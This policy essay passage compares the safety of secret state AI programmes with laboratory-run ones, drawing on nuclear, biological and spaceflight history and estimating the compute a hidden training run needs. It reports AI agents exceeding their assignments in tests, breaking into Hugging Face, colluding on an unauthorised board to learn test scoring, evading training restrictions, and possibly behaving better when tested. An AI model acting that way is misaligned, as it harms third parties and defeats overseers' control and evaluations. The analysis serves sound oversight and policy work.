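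The Force has otherwise produced little publicly. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating law enforcement and countering misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the whole effort lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

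### Specialists who work for the state

A state programme would have specialists too, and several governments already employ some.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, hires researchers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. In September 2026 it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests, which are in place for users of the released model, were off for the test. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for on computers outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Public servants had thus measured how often a model exceeded its instructions and found that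 the newer model did so more often than the earlier one.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2025 tests, it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The NSA has had its own chief AI officer, Vinh Nguyen, who now advises on AI policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. The government can also consult the National Academies. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes a recent rapid assessment of AI and cybersecurity by the Academies' experts.

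The scientists at the British and American institutes are the best evidence that state control need not mean control by people who know nothing. Some of them could work at a leading laboratory, and they have no product to sell. But neither institute can forbid a release, and both depend on companies for early access. The Pentagon's board for removing barriers can waive requirements, while a public institute outside the department can only advise. A secret programme could hire the same scientists and still give them only an advisory role.

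### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese state bodies have openly discussed loss of control of AI. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged possible problems in controlling frontier AI and aligning it with human intent. China's national cybersecurity standards committee went further in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, writing that it could not rule out future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. A revised version in 2025 added preventing loss of control to its basic principles.

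Senior leaders have spoken in more general terms. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without reliable brakes. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

China's actions are harder to assess. The government can restrain its companies. In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable humanlike AI characters because of new rules, according to the South China Morning Post. But those rules concern chatbots' effects on users, and the safety framework is non-binding guidance. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

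This shows that at least some Chinese officials have heard of the danger, but not how they would choose if caution meant letting the United States get ahead. Speeches at international meetings commit officials to little, and the Chinese military does not publish how it weighs speed against control.

### What the laboratories did

OpenAI's worst known incident began in July 2026, when agents in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

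METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

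OpenAI's specialists knew that their models were good at hacking, because they were testing that ability, but they still failed to isolate them. The victim discovered the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. A critic of state control could fairly ask whether officials would have done worse. OpenAI did at least let outsiders investigate and publish their findings.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, and the visa applications became public in October.

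Anthropic had also loosened an important commitment, its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth. The racing model described earlier predicts this choice, since a developer with a short lead can't do much safety work without losing that lead. Anthropic's researchers presumably understood the danger at least as well after the change as before it.

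The laboratories have also delayed their own work over safety concerns. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters.

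Laboratory employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for a coordinated slowdown and for companies to let in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators in too.

The shelved release is the most impressive of these examples, because the company's own tests stopped a product before it reached the public. Most of the pauses came after something had already escaped, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI ended its hold on the big training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework, and two days later it began the release. Access was limited at first, and the public version refuses advanced hacking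 requests, but two days is a very short time between announcing a danger and starting to sell the product.

### Knowing a danger and acting on it

Surveys show that officials and AI researchers differ in their knowledge of AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The two groups are poorly matched for this comparison, because local officials do not run national AI programmes and most of the researchers did not work at the leading laboratories.

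Incentives can outweigh a difference in knowledge. Suppose a laboratory director correctly puts the chance of disaster at 10% and counts a disaster as a loss of 100, so her expected loss is 10. If finishing first is worth 15 to her, she goes ahead. An official who wrongly puts the chance at 2% expects a loss of only 2, but he will still cancel the project if finishing first is worth just 1 to him. A smaller prize, a penalty or someone with the power to overrule the director could stop her project, but more research into the risk wouldn't, because her estimate is already correct.

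There was a lot of money to be made from AI in 2026. In the same week that news broke of the shelved model, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Officials don't usually get rich from a successful project, but they have strong incentives to approve one. Hegseth's strategy treats falling behind as the main danger, so an official who delays a project has to explain the delay. An official who approves it will probably have moved on before any hidden flaw appears.

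In both companies and secret state programmes, the people who know most may not make the decision. A company's researchers answer to executives, and executives answer to investors. Engineers opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and their managers overruled them. A laboratory scientist who moved to a secret state programme would still have her knowledge, but she would no longer be free to resign and explain why in public.

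The companies' record also looks worse than the state's partly because more of it is public. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their failures, and METR checked one of those accounts. Suppose that a company and a classified programme each have ten serious incidents, and that each incident has an 80% chance of becoming public at the company but only a 5% chance in the programme. The public would then learn of about eight incidents at the company, and there would be a 60% chance that it learned of none in the programme.

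Outsiders can't conclude from the 2026 incidents that companies are more careless than the state. Hegseth's AI projects report monthly to the deputy secretary of war, not to the public, and Hegseth asked for those reports to focus on speed. The reporting system that Michael is building could improve the comparison if government programmes had to use it too, but so far the Force has described it as a system for companies.

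## What secrecy did to safety in earlier programmes

Older secret programmes are easier to compare with open ones than the classified AI work of 2026 is, because their records have had decades to come out. Physicists or engineers ran some, and soldiers or party officials ran others, so secrecy and expertise can be looked at separately, at least roughly.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project divided its work between several sites. Physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the atomic bomb. The plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. The Army wanted all information about the bomb to stay at Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know what they were making.

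The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, describes how this nearly went wrong. The plant kept making mistakes when it measured its uranium-235, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, which the Army at first refused to allow. There he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water, and they told him they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. He asked whether it would explode, which nobody there had considered.

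Too much uranium-235 in one place starts a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split other atoms. The Army knew roughly how many kilograms a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium, so it assumed there was no danger. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, whereas a little over 800 grams can be enough in water. The burst of radiation could have killed anyone nearby, though there would not have been an atomic explosion.

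The officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed, and the workers knew they were storing uranium in water. Only someone who knew both facts and the physics connecting them could see the danger.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The plant only had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart.

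A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood how the plant worked. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would otherwise refuse responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel agreed. The engineers then formed groups, did their own calculations and designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to let uranium build up. When they showed Feynman the drawings, he pointed at a symbol mainly to find out whether it was a valve. It was, and the engineers realised they had overlooked what would happen if it stuck.

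A list of rules would have covered the tanks and boxes Feynman had seen, but not a plant that didn't exist yet. The explanation let the engineers work out most of the new dangers themselves.

This is one man's recollection, decades later, of events in which he casts himself as the hero, and nobody can know whether an accident would have happened without him. But the hazard was real. In June 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. The site's engineers had understood the physics for years by then, so understanding it was not enough to prevent every accident.

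The colonel deserves some credit too. He was not a physicist, but he changed his mind quickly when a specialist explained the problem. It helped that the specialist had instructions from his director to insist.

Feynman saw something similar at Los Alamos, where he took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, they finished nine in three months. They also found a way to correct an error without restarting the calculation. Feynman credits only the explanation, but he had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group had begun to run several problems at once.

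The Manhattan Project had a good record on ordinary accidents. Between January 1943 and June 1945 it had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, about 62% below the level in private industry, according to the Nuclear Museum. Secrecy evidently didn't stop the Army from running safe building sites, where foremen understood the hazards. These figures leave out illnesses that radiation caused years later. They also end just before the first bomb test, and the Army did not warn people living downwind of it.

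### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project's physicists dealt more successfully with a much larger danger. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. Oppenheimer went to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and they concluded that they needed experiments to be sure. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, so the physicists had to rely on calculation.

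Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reasoned in LA-602, a secret report of August 1946, that burning could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Most of the loss comes from electrons in the hot gas, which give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. Where the three physicists lacked a measurement, they chose the value that made ignition most likely. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they meet, however slowly they are moving.

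Even then, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. The bombs heated the air to only a few million degrees. In the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists concluded that a chain reaction in the air was unlikely at any temperature. They were less confident at the end of the report, where they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and called further work "highly desirable".

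Physicists at Oak Ridge did that work in the early 1950s, measuring the reactions with a new accelerator. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements were wanted. This did no obvious harm, because a physicist can measure a reaction correctly without knowing who will use the result. A worker who moves uranium around a plant, however, needs to know what makes it dangerous.

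#### Who knew, and how much risk they accepted

Compton reportedly decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The novelist Pearl S. Buck published this account in 1959 after talking to him. Bethe rejected it in 1976, writing that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a review of such cases by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, notes that Compton never disputed Buck's account and that his is the only documented attempt to set a limit on the risk. Given the world's population at the time, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

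Bethe was right about the physics, but it is less clear how sure everyone was before the test. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets shortly beforehand on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe thought Fermi was mocking Teller. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Fermi had real doubts. He also quotes David Hawkins, the project's official historian, who told him that the physicists never proved before the test that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero.

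The public knew nothing about the question of whether a test might end the world, and LA-602 remained secret until 1979. Some officials did hear of the risk. AI Impacts quotes a scientist who complained that it had got into a document sent to Washington, where every so often somebody would notice it and ask about it again. Those officials were doing their job by asking. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that there is no evidence that any elected politician knew, and that no disinterested expert reviewed the calculation. Ellsberg was harsher, telling The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth.

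In Germany, by contrast, the question reached the head of government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Germany gave up on a bomb mainly because it would take too long and use too many resources, so the episode does not show that Hitler was more careful than Compton.

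Physicists faced a similar question in public in 1999, when newspapers suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked a committee to assess the danger, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made their own estimate. The CERN group put the risk at no more than two in a hundred million and called this limit safe. Adrian Kent, a physicist with no part in the experiment, objected that with six billion people in the world, a risk that high would equal 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven committee called its own limits comfortable in a first draft, but in the final version declined to decide what risk was acceptable.

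Kent noticed that physicists had presented a moral judgement as a technical one, though he found no error in their physics. Compton's limit of three in a million was the same kind of judgement about a larger risk, and secrecy kept anyone like Kent from questioning it.

### Mistakes by people who knew the physics

Secrecy contributed little to the deaths of two Los Alamos physicists, who understood the dangers of their experiments extremely well. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction, and he dropped one onto it. The following May, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell from closing around the same plutonium, and the screwdriver slipped. Colleagues knew about the risks both men were taking, but Los Alamos switched from doing such experiments by hand to running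 them by remote control only after Slotin's death.

A larger error came from a gap in the physicists' own knowledge. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and got 15 million. Lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, produced extra fuel when fast neutrons hit it. The designers had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

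Some of the world's best nuclear physicists worked on these weapons, and they were right about nitrogen in the air but wrong about lithium in the bomb. LA-602 could replace each unknown number with a pessimistic guess because the unknowns had been identified. That method could not have caught the mistake about lithium-7, because nobody makes a pessimistic guess about a reaction they think is irrelevant. An outside reviewer might have asked about lithium-7, but one with the same training could easily have made the same assumption, as in the reviewer calculation earlier.

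### Racing against rivals who weren't there

Secrecy can also affect the decision to take a risk in the first place, by hiding how far behind a feared rival is.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent years trying to keep it secret. By 1939 he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he helped write Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. His fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered how to split uranium. But in 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb programme, because Speer and his physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project therefore spent most of its existence trying to beat Germany to the bomb after Germany had given up on building one.

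In late 1944, an American scientific intelligence team captured German papers in Strasbourg that gave the Allies strong evidence that Germany had no bomb effort. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned this around then and left the project. The security authorities pressed him not to tell his colleagues why, and he agreed. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Secrecy made it harder for others to follow him, but it can't be the whole explanation. People who have spent years on a project also find new reasons to finish it, and work at Los Alamos continued after May 1945, when everyone there knew that Germany had surrendered.

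Szilard's secrecy may also have done some good. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. If it did slow them, specialists made the world safer by keeping a discovery from a dangerous government, without hiding it from colleagues who could check it.

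The second false race took place in the late 1950s. Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. With that many, it might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked up to 70 hours a week on the problem, and he didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

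The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Soviet secrecy had made the boast hard to check. According to Ellsberg, new intelligence in 1961 showed four Soviet missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. The formal estimate that September was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than several hundred.

American secrecy slowed the correction of the missile gap estimates. The Army and Navy had doubted the high figures, but few people outside the intelligence agencies could weigh their arguments against the Air Force's. The government then classified the new estimate above Top Secret, so many people who had planned for the missile gap never learned that it did not exist. Ellsberg later wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because they gave him access to secret estimates that he trusted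 too much.

However, American satellites, which were among the government's most closely guarded secrets, supplied much of the evidence that ended the belief in a missile gap. A secret intelligence programme can therefore correct a false belief about a rival, but only if the people who act on that belief are allowed to see the new evidence.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans would cheat, and greatly expanded their own programme in secret.

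In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with what looked like pneumonia. Pathologists found that it was anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but the pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

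The official story lasted 13 years. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to scientists in the United States, and some, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it.

Meselson then led a team to the city and worked out with them what had happened. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in exactly this direction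 on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have produced cases along the path of the wind. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause all the deaths.

Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager in the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, gives a cause for the accident in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He writes that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note about it, but nobody recorded the removal in the official log. The next shift started the machinery without the filter, and several hours passed before anyone noticed. Alibek was not there and heard the story from others, so the details may be wrong.

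Secrecy did its clearest damage after the leak, since a missing filter could cause an accident in an open laboratory too. Many people fell ill more than a week after they breathed in the spores, and antibiotics can prevent anthrax during that time. If the staff knew about the leak within hours, as Alibek claims, an immediate warning could have saved many of the victims. Instead, local doctors had to identify the disease by examining the bodies. Residents also never had a chance to object to a germ weapons plant in the middle of their city.

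The military scientists who ran the plant knew a great deal about anthrax, and party and security officials ran the cover-up, so ignorance was not to blame. According to Alibek, the programme later moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and kept growing.

### Challenger

The space shuttle was a public programme, and millions of people saw it fail. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint.

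The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, recommended against launching below 12°C. It was about 2°C when the shuttle took off. NASA managers had challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after one manager asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected.

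Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he writes that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared these estimates with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights.

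The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, one or two losses would be expected over that many flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

The shuttle programme was public, and outsiders knew when NASA would launch and who was on board. They didn't know that the engineers had recommended a delay, because that conversation was private. Publicity about the programme therefore did nothing to protect the crew, and it may even have made the managers keener to launch on time.

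The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's engineers and managers had both gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings, because earlier shuttles had returned safely with it. Many of the managers had themselves trained as engineers, but their engineering knowledge did not protect them from this reasoning.

Openness made the biggest difference after the Challenger accident. The commission held public hearings, where Feynman dipped a piece of O-ring material in iced water to show that it lost its springiness in the cold. The final report came out in just over four months, while the Sverdlovsk study took 15 years. But NASA didn't learn enough from the report. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return, after managers had dismissed engineers' worries about a piece of foam that had hit the wing. Investigators found many of the same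 habits that had led to the loss of Challenger.

### Reactors in submarines

The Columbia investigators looked for organisations that handled dangerous technology better, and one of their main examples was Naval Reactors, one of the most secretive offices in the US government. It has run the Navy's nuclear power plants since the late 1940s, and it classifies their designs and much about how they perform. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, led the office for more than 30 years, and his successors have also been trained in nuclear engineering.

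The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a reactor accident. If the true accident rate were 1 in 2,300 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. The Navy is reporting on itself, but its reactors regularly enter ports at home and abroad, where a large release of radiation would be hard to hide.

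The investigators and other admirers credit several practices:

- Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and rejected many of them. They then had long training, with repeated examinations.
- The same office is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal, so it can't pass a problem on to somebody else. Its director now serves for eight years, which is long enough to have to live with his own decisions.
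- Managers are supposed to seek out bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a decision, they have to make the case against it themselves.
- Staff report small faults before these become large ones, and they study other organisations' accidents, including Challenger.
- Civilian nuclear experts outside the Navy review the designs, and the office publishes yearly figures on radiation exposure.

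The office therefore keeps its designs from the public but shares them with some outsiders. Unlike the Army at Oak Ridge, it doesn't rely on its staff to guess which facts matter. Submarine operators learn why a reactor is dangerous as well as which switch to turn.

A submarine can be unsafe even if its reactor is safe. The USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. A shutdown that protected the reactor may have contributed to the crew's deaths.

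The Soviet navy used similar technology in even greater secrecy and had a much worse safety record. In 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its cooling, and eight sailors who repaired it died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refuelling killed ten people near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union hid both accidents from its public. The Soviet navy had capable nuclear engineers too, but they worked under great pressure to match the Americans and had fewer people who could tell them to stop. Neither secrecy nor expertise alone can therefore explain why one navy did well.

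### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by whether the work was secret and by who made the decision that mattered most. Some are hard to place. Scientists ran the plant at Sverdlovsk, for example, but officials decided what to tell the city.

| | Specialists decided | Officials or managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | Atmospheric ignition: correct, but with no independent review. Daghlian and Slotin: two deaths from known risks. Castle Bravo: an explosion two and a half times as large as expected. US naval reactors: no reactor accident reported. | Oak Ridge: a hidden danger until a physicist visited. The German bomb and the missile gap: races against much weaker rivals, which specialists also believed in. Sverdlovsk: at least 66 deaths and a false explanation for 13 years. |
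| **Open** | The Brookhaven collider: no harm, and public criticism of the risk limit. Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause, then agreed rules. | Challenger: seven deaths after managers overruled engineers, then a public inquiry within months. |

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments, and they did, although some disagreed. The pause was easier because the biologists weren't racing an enemy. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California, with 12 journalists present, drew up safety rules. AI Impacts notes that Berg later thought the biologists had overestimated the danger, but that caution had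 been sensible when they had no data.

Specialists did better than officials overall, but when officials failed, specialists' warnings had often gone unheard. The technical leaders of Naval Reactors could act on what they knew, but Thiokol's engineers couldn't, and Segrè almost didn't get to Oak Ridge. Having someone who understands the danger and can stop the work seems to matter more than having a scientist at the top.

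Secrecy often delayed the discovery or correction of accidents, though it did not always cause them. It also kept people from hearing about risks to their own lives. Secrecy did the most harm when it divided people inside a programme or hid an accident from those it affected, and far less when it kept a reactor design from foreign spies.

These few famous cases can show how secrecy causes harm, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often it does. Historians are drawn to accidents and near misses, and may never write about a secret laboratory that worked safely for 40 years. Some harmful cases are missing too, because a successful cover-up leaves nothing to study. If the Soviet Union had survived and the pathologists had thrown away their samples, textbooks might still blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat.

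### Where AI differs

Los Alamos could solve Oak Ridge's problem by sending someone to explain it, because its physicists already knew what water does to neutrons. Feynman's group could calculate how many boxes could safely stand in a room. There may be no one with equivalent knowledge of advanced AI. Researchers know how to reduce some kinds of bad behaviour, but they can't calculate how capable a model may become before it is unsafe. AI Impacts observes that AI researchers, unlike nuclear physicists, have no agreed method for estimating the risk of extinction. Even if a secret AI programme told its staff everything it knew, they could therefore still lack the information they needed to work safely.

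In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is loose, since the researchers were judging AI's long-term effects and Compton was judging one project. But nobody has a calculation that puts the risk from AI below Compton's limit, as he had for his project.

Naval Reactors learned from thousands of reactor-years with machines that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, so lessons from one model may not apply to the next. An AI model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a reactor cannot do. A long record without accidents would therefore be less reassuring for such a model than for a submarine reactor.

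Software can also spread in a way that uranium can't. The Oak Ridge accident of 1958 affected eight people near one drum, and the anthrax from Sverdlovsk killed up to about 50 kilometres away. A thief can copy stolen weights any number of times, and a model that escaped its operators might copy itself. Keeping weights secret is therefore more useful than keeping most earlier technologies secret. But hiding an escape is also more dangerous, because other organisations would need to know quickly which computers to check.

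## Whether a secret programme could be discovered

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in a library. Two years earlier he and a colleague had found that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and he wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British researchers had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Szilard had wanted this silence in order to keep discoveries from Germany, but Flerov concluded from it that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

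Stalin's government had other sources besides Flerov. Its spies in Britain reported on bomb research in 1941, and at least four people at Los Alamos later passed it secrets. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, described the design of the plutonium bomb. Most members of Congress, meanwhile, voted for the project's money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

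A foreign rival might discover a secret AI programme before the taxpayers who fund it do. Its intelligence service has spies and its own satellites, while legislators and journalists rely mainly on documents, commercial satellite images and insiders, who may break the law by talking to them.

Flerov's method of noticing that scientists had stopped publishing would work less well on AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. It would be more suspicious if a group of well-known researchers left their jobs at about the same time and stopped appearing at conferences. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Most concentrate on chips and buildings, and only two include tracking where researchers work.

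### How much power a training run needs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Suppose a state wanted to do the same amount of training in 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, with chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and average 40% of that speed. Their top speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, which many companies used for AI training in 2023 and 2024.

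Each chip then performs about 4.1 × 10²¹ operations (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million), so reaching 5 × 10²⁶ takes about 120,000 chips. If each one uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 170 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 140,000 American homes use on average. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. At that rate, 120,000 chips would need nearly 160 MW.

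In September 2026 Epoch listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. The imaginary run would need less than a fifth of that power.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chips averaged 30% of their top speed, the run would need about 160,000 of them and 225 MW. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. But the calculation covers only one training run, and a real programme would also need chips for experiments and for using the finished model.

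Better training methods could shrink the project quickly. If they let developers reach the same capability with a third as many operations each year, the requirements would fall like this:

| Time from now | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 120,000 | 170 MW |
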